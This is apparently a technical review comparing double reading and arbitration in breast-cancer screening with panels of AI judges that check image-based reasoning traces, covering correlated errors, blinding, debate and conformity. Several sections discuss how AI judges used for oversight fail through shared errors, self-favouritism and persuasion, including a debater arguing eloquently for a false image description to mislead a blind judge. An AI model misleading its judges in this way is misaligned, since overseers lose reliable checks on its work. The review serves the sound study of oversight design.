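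Another 162 women were diagnosed with breast cancer between this screening and the next. Including these interval cancers, there were 866 cancers. The first reader found 71.1% of them, and the two readers together found 80.6%. If both readers were equally sensitive, the formula gives an error correlation of about 0.54.

An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), found a smaller benefit in 106,093 screening examinations read by eight radiologists in changing pairs. Adding a second reader raised mean sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the readers were equally sensitive and their errors uncorrelated, the increase would have been 23 points instead of 4.7. Assuming equal sensitivity, the implied correlation between their errors is about 0.8. That assumption is reasonable on average, since the same eight people served as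 both first and second readers. But their individual sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and the two breast specialists among them found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

Consensus discussion hardly affects this estimate. When two radiologists disagreed, they discussed the case and referred the woman for tests if at least one of them still thought it necessary. Referring every woman either radiologist flagged would have raised sensitivity to only 68.8%.

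Cancers that were invisible on the mammogram matter much more. Some interval cancers only start to grow after the screening, and others don't show on the image. Every reader misses these, which raises the correlation even if the readers share no weaknesses. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reports that only 20–25% of interval cancers are visible on earlier mammograms. If a quarter of the 162 interval cancers that Coolen and colleagues counted were visible, the first reader found 616 of 744 visible cancers, and the correlation falls from 0.54 to about 0.23. The same adjustment to the roughly 206 cancers that screening missed in the earlier study lowers its correlation from 0.8 to about 0.6.

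The earlier study's second readers could also see the first opinion, though they tried not to look at it before making up their own minds. This may explain part of the remaining difference between 0.6 and 0.2, but the earlier study also used film and referred far fewer women. Even in the later study, both radiologists could see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman, which may have made their errors more alike.

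### Does blinding the second reader help?

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with blinded ones who could not, across 43 English screening centres and 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and non-blinded ones in 33.0%, so seeing a recall seems to persuade some second readers to agree with it. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing that decision made almost no difference.

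After settling any disagreements, the centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was not. They detected cancer at about the same rate, in 0.88% and 0.86% of women. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer in the blinded group and 20.6% in the non-blinded group.

Blinding may not have caused all of this difference, because the centres mostly chose one method or the other. The first readers, who could not have seen a second opinion, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% versus 5.35%). In six centres that used both methods, the recall rate was still lower with blinding, which makes it more plausible that blinding had an effect.

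Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch comparison with a larger effect. Sensitivity was 83% with blinded double reading and 76% without, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless findings. The English centres send disagreements to a further reader, but the Dutch programme did not, so extra disagreements there could lead directly to extra recalls. This explains why blinding raised recalls in the Netherlands and lowered them in England, but it doesn't fully explain the gain in sensitivity. Blinding can reveal more cancers under the Dutch rule only if second readers find more of what first readers passed over, and there is no sign of that in the English data. However, most recalls are false positives, so an effect limited to cancers might not show up in the English recall figures.

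Researchers have also tried to make two readers' errors less alike by changing the order in which they read. In English screening, the two readers normally go through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if they tire, both will read the same women's mammograms worst. The protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes a trial that randomly assigned batches to the usual order or to a new one, in which one reader goes forwards and the other backwards. The researchers expected readers to find more cancers with the new order.

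Reversing the order made no difference, because fatigue was not causing readers to miss cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, using the trial's data on more than a million women. Readers did not find fewer cancers over as many as 200 mammograms without a break of at least 20 minutes. They became faster, and their recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

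### Panels of AI judges

Developers often combine several AI judges in a panel and take a majority vote, hoping that one judge will catch another's mistakes. To measure how much information such a panel provides, researchers use the effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, it is:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Three judges whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.5 independent judges. The formula describes how much the average of their votes varies, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

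*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on text, asking whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

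Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible answers. His simulation accounts for items that people found hard, but it cannot account for items that are hard only for models.

Stronger judges' errors are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two written answers. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight one.

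Part of the 0.56 may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two judges each err on 5% of pairs, independently of each other, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, so their measured accuracy will be about 92% and their errors will seem to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, but for a panel of small models that made many more errors of their own, where a few bad labels matter less.

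Adding small judges to a panel of strong ones makes the errors more varied but lowers the average quality of the votes. On one set of pairs, a majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11. On a harder set about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A panel can help even when its judges make many of the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the votes of 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

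The correlation *r* records only whether two models are both wrong. For a judge, it also matters whether they give the *same* wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. But one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models.

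Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges without an answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. They also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes did not recognise.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that resemble them, even after accounting for accuracy. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, uses the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer:

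*CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A CAPA of 0 means that two models overlap no more than unrelated models with the same accuracy would by chance. In one comparison, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. As Goel and colleagues point out, these are correlations and do not prove that similarity itself causes the favouritism.

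### Shared errors about images

All of these measurements, except perhaps those in *SynthAVE*, come from text. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured correlations for images by having 17 open vision-language models from eight families answer three sets of questions about pictures.

| | General questions (VQAv2) | Reading text (TextVQA) | Everyday scenes (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a family | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
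| Correlation across families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Effective voters among 17 models | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Bugaud calculates effective voters somewhat differently from Kohli, using the full pattern of correlations. A panel with just the best model from each family did about as well as all 17 models on the general questions and the everyday scenes, but was 0.7 points less accurate on the text-reading questions.

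These correlations help to estimate how much harder a model's real mistakes are to catch than planted ones. When a trace contains a real misreading, the answering model has already failed on that image. Dividing the share that both readers miss by the share that one reader misses gives the chance that the judge fails there too:

*chance that the judge also misreads the image = (1 − s) + r × s*

Suppose the answering model and the judge each read 80% of images correctly. If their errors were uncorrelated, the judge would misread 20% of the images that the answering model misread. With a correlation of 0.53, the value for models from different families on the general questions, it would misread 62% of them. With 0.67, the value for models from the same family, it would misread 74%. If errors were planted without regard to what the answering model can read, the judge would still misread about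 20% of the images involved.

A judge may still catch some of these errors. If the answering model reads bar B as 45 and the judge reads it as 65, both are wrong, but the judge will see that the values don't match and reject the trace. Bugaud's correlations may also be too high, because some questions have disputed answers. The 62% shows how much the choice of test images matters, but the share of misreadings that a judge would accept is therefore probably lower.

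Models share some errors because some images are hard, but different models also seem to neglect the same images. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much this changed the probabilities of a model's possible answers. For each of six models, Zhang ranked the images by the size of this change. The rankings correlated at 0.51 on average between models in the same family and 0.37 between models in different families, so the images least affected by blurring tended to be the same across models. In six examples, three models all gave a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant region hardly changed their answers.

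Zhang tested all six models on 83 images where one of them had hardly reacted to the blurring. A simple classifier given only the output of a model's vision component could tell blurred images from sharp ones in 72–79% of cases, but the model's top answer changed in only 2–11%. This supports the view that models often fail to use visual information they have, although noticing blur is easier than reading a detail. A model can also be right to ignore blur if a large object is still recognisable. On one benchmark, a model made errors on 15% of the images where blurring had the least effect and 25% of those where it had the most.

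Models can also share a weakness that people lack. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked models to follow a spiral line and name the coloured dots along it in order. When the turns of the spiral were far apart, GPT-5.4 got 94.7% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Kimi K3 91.3%. When the turns were close together, these figures fell to 20.3%, 48.3% and 8.7%, while people still got 98.6% right. Models often jumped to a neighbouring turn and continued from there. A second model from another company would be a poor check on such a task, much worse than a person.

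### Which changes might make errors less alike?

Running the same model again adds little. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, separate runs on the same images agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.96. Changing the instructions doesn't help much either. Hossain and colleagues found that judges given different styles of prompt made errors as similar as judges given the same style. Kohli's panel stayed at about two effective votes under several prompts and temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

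A judge from another model family is a better choice, but the gain may be modest. In the example with 80% accuracy, switching families lowers the judge's chance of misreading the same image from 74% to 62%. Models from different companies can also share errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. Developers should measure how often two models make the same errors instead of assuming that models from different companies are independent.

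Another crop or a higher resolution can help if both models miss a detail because it is too small, as enlarged crops did in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. But doubling the resolution did not substantially improve results on the spirals, where the problem was following the line. A change helps only if it removes a cause of the shared errors, as with the reversed reading order in CO-OPS. A judge could also read the image at two scales and flag any claim on which its readings differ, though this would miss every error that persists at both.

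Hiding the trace keeps the judge from copying the answering model's reading, so it should prevent many of the anchoring errors that Park and colleagues found, though not the judge's own misreadings. In a panel, each judge should also give its verdict before it sees any other judge's.

The English screening results suggest that seeing another reader's conclusion mainly makes radiologists more likely to agree that something is wrong. AI judges may be biased the other way, because Cai and colleagues found that a plausible explanation made judges less likely to reject an answer. That bias is more harmful in a judge meant to catch misreadings, so hiding the trace may matter more for AI judges than blinding does for radiologists.

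None of these image studies measured how hiding the trace or changing the crop affects the correlation between a judge's errors and the answering model's. Measuring this takes a fairly large sample of images with known contents. If two models are each 80% accurate and both fail on the same 12 of 100 images, the best estimate of the correlation is 0.5, but the true value could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.9. With 400 images and the same rates, the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.7.

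## How disagreements are settled by consensus or arbitration

When two readers disagree about an image, the programme needs a way to reach a single decision. It can act if either reader flags the case, act only if both do, have the readers discuss it (consensus), or give it to a further reader who decides (arbitration).

Take 1,000 cases, which could be scans or reasoning traces, and suppose that 100 of them contain something a reader should flag. Each of two readers flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 clean cases. Their errors overlap, with a correlation of about 0.5 for misses and 0.4 for false alarms:

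| | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed cases | 72 | 16 | 12 |
| 900 clean cases | 45 | 90 | 765 |

The readers disagree about 106 cases, of which 16 are flawed and 90 are clean. We assume that if they settle these cases by discussion, they uphold the flag in 12 of the flawed cases and 21 of the clean ones. If a third reader decides alone, we assume that reader upholds it in 10 of the flawed cases and 18 of the clean ones.

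| Rule | Flawed cases caught (sensitivity) | Clean cases flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 80 (80%) | 90 (10%) |
| Act if either flags | 88 (88%) | 135 (15%) |
| Act only if both flag | 72 (72%) | 45 (5%) |
| Discuss disputes | 84 (84%) | 66 (7.3%) |
| Refer disputes to a further reader | 82 (82%) | 63 (7%) |

The small difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the assumptions. But as long as only disputes go to discussion or arbitration, the results must fall between those of the two simple rules. They can also improve on a single reader in both columns, which neither simple rule can do.

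If the third reader cannot see the first two opinions, arbitration gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of three, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. It also requires fewer readings, 2,106 here instead of 3,000.

### Findings that consensus dismisses

Radiologists in Norway's breast-screening programme settle disagreements by discussion. Two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss whether to recall the woman, and they consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. Martiniussen and colleagues analysed the results for 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017.

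For 35,818 women (7.4%), one radiologist flagged the mammogram and the other cleared it. After discussion, the programme recalled 8,810 of them and found 697 cancers, 23% of all cancers found at screening. Of the 27,008 women it did not recall, 340 were diagnosed with breast cancer before or at the next screening, two years later.

A radiologist had flagged each of the 340 mammograms, but some of the cancers may have developed later or away from the suspicious spot. A comparison with the women whom both radiologists cleared gives a rough idea of how many did. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

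| First readings and outcome | Women | Later cancers | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cleared | 437,096 | 2,385 | 5.5 |
| One flagged, then dismissed | 27,008 | 340 | 12.6 |
| Both flagged, then dismissed | 3,234 | 54 | 16.7 |

If the 27,008 women had developed cancer at the same rate as cleared women, about 147 of them would have had a later cancer. That leaves about 190 cancers that may have been connected with what the radiologist saw, although women with hard-to-read mammograms may also be at higher risk. Discussion upheld between 67% (if about 340 findings were lost) and 78% (if about 190 were) of the flags that pointed to a cancer. It upheld 23% of the other flags.

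These dismissals were defensible. If the programme had recalled all 27,008 women, its recall rate would have risen from 4.1% to 9.6%, and at most one in 79 of the extra women would have had cancer. But a dismissed mammogram counts as negative, so the woman waits the usual two years for her next screening. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest an additional screening after one year, though they expect this to increase false positives and the radiologists' workload.

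The last row of the table shows that discussion can also overturn agreement. Norwegian radiologists discuss the cases that both readers flagged, and they dismissed 3,234 of them. A programme that dismisses such cases could have a lower sensitivity than one that acts only when both readers flag a case.

Neither discussion nor arbitration can help with a cancer that both readers miss, because nobody raises the case. Of the 911 interval cancers, 735 (81%) appeared after both readers had found no cancer. Many of these were probably invisible at the time, so 81% overstates the share that the radiologists overlooked. In the worked example, a perfect arbiter would raise sensitivity only to 88%, because 12 of the flawed cases would never reach it.

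### Consensus compared with a third reader

Robinson and Johnston reviewed two years of consensus meetings at a screening unit in Northern Ireland (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). The unit discussed 815 women with disputed mammograms at these meetings and recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) describes a unit in Coventry that sent disputes to a third reader.

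| Programme | Method | Disputes | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Consensus | 815 | 38% | 40 | 4.9 |
| Coventry | Third reader | 5,635 | 27% | 128 | 2.3 |
| Norway | Consensus, third reader if needed | 35,818 | 25% | 697 | 1.9 |

The unit in Northern Ireland found twice as many cancers per dispute as Coventry, but this doesn't show that discussion works better, because the yield depends on what the readers disagree about. In Norway, a score of "probably benign" from one radiologist is enough to start a discussion, so there are many disputes and few of them turn out to be cancer. Neither British audit reports how many of the dismissed women later had cancer, so their figures can't be used to measure sensitivity.

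A fair comparison would send the same disputed mammograms both to a discussion and to a third reader, but no such trial seems to have been published. The closest substitute is a pair of before-and-after audits from the same collection of abstracts. Omidiji and colleagues report that recall at women's first screenings in Plymouth fell from 12.4% to 8.4% after the unit began holding consensus meetings on nearly all recalls from those screenings. In Gateshead, a third reader already settled disputes. Morrell and colleagues report that recall at first screenings there fell from 7.1% to 4.6% after the unit also sent that reader the cases that both initial readers had flagged. Both reductions are about a third.

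Cancer detection rose in both units, from 6.2 to 13.8 per 1,000 women in Plymouth and from 13.2 to 16.5 in Gateshead. The new procedures cannot have caused this directly, because people who review only flagged cases can remove recalls but can't add any. The readers may have flagged more freely once they knew somebody would check, or the women screened may have differed. Gateshead was given a lower recall target at the same time, which may explain some of its reduction in recalls.

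Audits can easily credit the meeting with work the readers did. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting* (2023) includes a report by Frost and colleagues on a weekly meeting at a clinic in Bath. The meeting discussed 395 patients and recalled 212, of whom 51 had cancer. Seven of those 51 had been flagged by only one reader. The second reading made it possible to find these seven, while the meeting itself spared 183 patients a recall. It is unknown whether any of the 183 had cancer.

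### Seniority and conformity

The number of cases that go to an arbiter depends heavily on which two people read them. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 Scottish cases read by 11 people in 81 pairings. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.58 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. The share of disputes that ended in a recall ranged from 0% to 100%, but the extremes probably come from a handful of disputes, because some pairs had read as few as 118 cases together.

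In this service, the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but can look at it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less (the correlation between agreement and how much more experience the second reader had was −0.40). A difference in skill alone should reduce agreement regardless of who reads first. The pattern therefore suggests that junior second readers looked at the senior reader's opinion and followed it, although De Vries and colleagues had no record of who looked.

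The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it did not count interval cancers, and many pairs had read too few cases to show a modest effect.

Deference of this kind also weakens arbitration, because when a second reader copies the first, there is no disagreement to send to a third. Cooper and colleagues think this is why English centres recalled more women when second readers could see the first decision. The copied recalls did not go to an arbiter, who might have dismissed them.

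None of these studies observed a consensus meeting, so the evidence on how rank affects a discussion is indirect. The classic conformity experiments at least used a visual task. As *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts, Solomon Asch placed one participant among seven to nine actors who gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about what they could all see. Participants agreed with the actors in about 32% of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%. In a 1990 version, the rate was 58% when the others belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when they did not.

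Radiologists at a meeting are colleagues, which should make conformity stronger, but they can point to the image and explain what they see. A faint shadow is also far less obvious than the right answer in Asch's test, and it can be sensible to defer to others when unsure. If only one reader flags a finding, the support of one other may still be enough to keep it under discussion.

Frontier language models also shift their answers towards a consensus, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) confirmed in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked a model the same question many times, before and after showing it an invented consensus, and compared the two distributions of answers. This separates conformity from random variation in the model's answers, which could look like conformity if the model were asked only once before and once after.

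### Votes, arbiters and debates among AI models

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. Two agents take opposite sides and try to convince the judge. Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. When the competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not falsify this evidence because every pixel came from the real picture, whereas a model that describes an image in words can misstate what the image shows.

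The more recent experiments test panels on answering questions about images rather than judging reasoning traces, so they are only a rough guide to how a panel of judges would perform.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six sets of image questions. In the vote, a model answered five times, reasoning step by step, and the most common answer won. In the cooperative debate, three copies of the model read each other's answers and could revise their own. In the adversarial debate, one copy had to argue against the other. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

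| Model | One direct answer | One step-by-step answer | Vote of five | Cooperative debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 39.1 |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 |

Cooperative debate beat a single direct answer by one to three points for three of the four models. Forcing a model to argue against an answer did much worse, and lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy by more than ten points. The comparison between debate and voting is unfair because the votes came from step-by-step answers, which were individually less accurate than direct answers for all four models. A vote of direct answers might have done about as well as debate.

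Longer debates helped little. A debate among three different small models scored 61.9% on three of the image sets, compared with 62.6% when the best model debated itself and 29.3% when the worst did. Mixing models therefore protected against choosing a bad model but did not improve on the best one.

Li, Duan and colleagues also examined 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In 17, at least one model had given the right answer, but it wasn't selected as the final answer. These resemble the two failures in screening, where both readers miss a cancer or readers dismiss a finding after discussing it. The 65 cases don't prove that debating caused the errors, because copies of one model often make the same mistake before they debate.

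*Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested three different open models, the largest with 38 billion parameters, on six sets of image questions. The best single model averaged 66.3%. When all three debated and then voted, the average was 69.6%. Having a judge pick the winner after the debate was no better than voting, at 69.1%, and required about one more model call per question. The paper does not report a vote without a debate, so the three-point gain may come mostly from using three models rather than from the discussion.

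In their pilot study, the three models agreed on 192 of 300 questions, and 34 of those shared answers were wrong. The panel also got 51 of the 108 disputed questions wrong. Sending only the disputed questions to an arbiter would therefore have left 34 of the panel's 85 errors (40%) uncorrected, however good the arbiter was.

### A judge who cannot see the image

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), Adhikari and Lapata had two small vision-language models debate questions about images on which they disagreed. Each model described the image and defended its own answer over two rounds, and then a larger language model that could not see the image judged the debate. For comparison, they ran "consultancy", in which a single model tries to convince the judge.

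| Debater | Its own accuracy on disputed questions | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |

The judge did better than any debater, but only 5.5 points better than the strongest one. With that model, consultancy, which has no opponent, worked almost as well as debate. An opponent mattered much more with the three weaker models, which all persuaded the judge in consultancy more often than they were right. An opponent therefore seems to protect a judge mainly against a bad adviser. When one debater was far better than the other, the judge sometimes did worse than the better debater alone.

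Some of the improvement may come from the judge's own ability rather than from the debate. The judge had 32 billion parameters and had been trained to reason at length, while the debaters had about seven billion. Two of the three question sets involve mathematics or college-level knowledge, so the judge could have solved some problems from the descriptions alone. Giving it the two descriptions without the arguments would show how much the debate added. Adhikari and Lapata warn that a model that argues eloquently for a false description can mislead a judge that cannot see the image, and they suggest giving the judge partial access to it.

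### Does discussion add looking, or only persuasion?

If discussion helps because it makes models look again, exchanging parts of the image should help more than exchanging words. *AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) tested this by varying what debaters could send each other. On questions about everyday scenes, debaters based on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68.9% when they exchanged only text and 71.2% when they exchanged only cropped regions of the image. With both, they scored 77.6%, used slightly less text and image data overall, and gave answers whose claims matched the image more often.

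Sending only the coordinates of a region lowered accuracy substantially, so the other model needed the image of the region itself. Yao and colleagues' cropping experiments showed that a cut-out can help a model with or without a debate, so part of the gain may come from the closer view. The right control would be a single model that received the same cut-outs.

Wang, Chang and colleagues built a procedure called EAGLE on a similar idea. Each model first answers alone, marks the regions of the image it relied on and describes what they show. If the answers, regions and descriptions all match, the procedure accepts the answer. Otherwise, each model sees the others' regions and can revise its response. If the models still disagree, the procedure favors the most common answer among those whose supporting models relied on the same part of the image.

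EAGLE averaged 72.7%, three points higher than ordinary debate with a vote. In one example, two models correctly answered that a person's backpack was grey, and the third answered white because it had mistaken a nearby chair for the backpack. It corrected its answer after seeing which region the others had marked. On four of the question sets, removing the marked regions lowered the score by 3.3 points, while replacing the final selection rule with a plain vote lowered it by only 1.4. More than one round of revision made the results worse, as did continuing after the models had agreed on the answer and region.

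In the pilot study, unanimous answers were right 86% of the time when the models had marked the same region and 78% when they hadn't. With 107 and 85 questions in the two groups, that difference could be due to chance. Models can also mark the same region and still make the same mistake, as when all three look at bar B and misread it as 45.

The benefit of discussion in these experiments seems to depend on whether it brings new visual evidence. The blind judge's results show that arguments alone carry some information, but Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations also led judges to accept wrong answers.

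### Designing a panel of AI judges

The designs differ in what members see, when they commit to an answer, and what the final decision is based on. In *iMAD* (2025), a debate method, debaters are told to justify their answers from the image, and the judge also sees it.

| Design | What members see | When answers become final | What triggers more work | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
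| Majority vote | Image | At once | Nothing | Answers |
| Cooperative debate | Image, others' answers and reasons | After the last round | Nothing, since every case gets a debate | Final answers |
| Adhikari and Lapata | Image, opponent's arguments | Before the debate | Different answers | Descriptions and arguments |
| *iMAD* | Image, full transcript | After the last round | A prediction that debate will help | Image and arguments |
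| EAGLE | Image, others' answers and regions | After revision | Different answers, regions or statements | Answers, regions and statements |

Nobody has compared these designs on perceptual claims in reasoning traces, but the evidence supports some choices. Suppose two judges check trace 1, which gives the value of bar B as 45 when it is 55. Each judge should read the bar from the image before seeing the trace or the other judge's reading, and the system should store that reading so that later discussion can't erase it.

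The trigger should compare the judges' readings as well as their verdicts. If one judge reads 55 and the other 65, both will reject the trace, but at least one of them has misread the chart. A difference larger than the tolerance is a reason to look again. Judges can also make the same error, which comparing them won't reveal, so a developer should have people check a random sample of the cases on which all the judges agreed.

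An arbiter for this dispute needs the image, because the arguments alone can't show whether B is at 45 or 55. The system should show it an enlarged view of the bar and ask how tall the bar is, without telling it what the others read. After answering, the arbiter can look at their arguments, which may point to something it overlooked, such as an unusual axis. The system should keep its answers from before and after seeing them, because a change without any new visual evidence suggests that the arguments merely persuaded it.

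The best rule also depends on the consequences of a mistake. For filtering training data, rejecting a trace on either flag is attractive because good traces are easy to replace. In the worked example, that rule keeps 777 traces, of which 12 (1.5%) are flawed, while requiring both flags keeps 883, of which 28 (3.2%) are flawed. Arbitration makes more sense when a rejection creates a lot of work, for instance because a person then has to examine the case. Even then, a dismissed flag should stay on record. Software can easily recheck a disputed region with a better model or a sharper image, whereas a screening programme has to call a woman back to the clinic.

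## What happened when AI became one of the readers in breast screening

Breast-screening programmes have used AI on the mammograms of several hundred thousand women, with radiologists still deciding whom to recall. The AI has had four different jobs, which differ in who sees what, and when:

- In marking, the AI marks suspicious areas and the radiologist sees the marks while reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, an experiment of this kind, the display also gave a score for the whole examination and one for each finding.
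- In independent second reading, the radiologist reads without seeing the AI's result. If either raises an alarm, people decide what to do.
- In triage, the AI scores each mammogram first, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists read it.
- In a safety net, the AI acts only after a radiologist has cleared a mammogram. If it finds the image highly suspicious, it asks for another look.

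The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pools studies of the first three jobs. A ratio of 1 means no change from the usual procedure, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Job of the AI | Cancers detected, ratio | Women recalled, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| Independent second reading | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
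| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |

These averages are hard to interpret, and the individual trials are more informative. The figures for marking come from only two American studies. The triage studies set their thresholds to preserve each programme's past sensitivity, which nearly guaranteed a detection ratio close to 1. For independent second reading, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The outliers were studies that counted an alarm from either reader as positive, so the rule for settling disagreements matters a great deal.

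### Older computer-aided detection

Before current AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked possible cancers on the images. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) report in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that CAD made an average of two false marks per examination, and about 400 for every mark that pointed to a cancer. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly every mark they saw, which probably made it easy to dismiss a correct one too.

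Gilbert and colleagues (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers on the same 28,204 British women. The single reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the two readers found 7.06, but the single reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for the two readers. At least one method found 227 cancers and both found 170 of them, so each found nearly 30 that the other missed. Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to show that a single reader with CAD was as accurate as two readers, partly because the follow-up was incomplete.

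### MASAI

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis. The AI sent mammograms with a low or intermediate score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. According to Lund University, it also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

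The table combines the main results of *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with earlier results from the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
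|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalled (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced the number of screen readings by 44.2%, from two human readings per woman to about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten women had only one human reader. Screening still detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group.

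The trial mainly tested whether saving so much reading would mean missing more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just under the 20% limit, so the trial met its standard, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but the researchers report these differences only descriptively.

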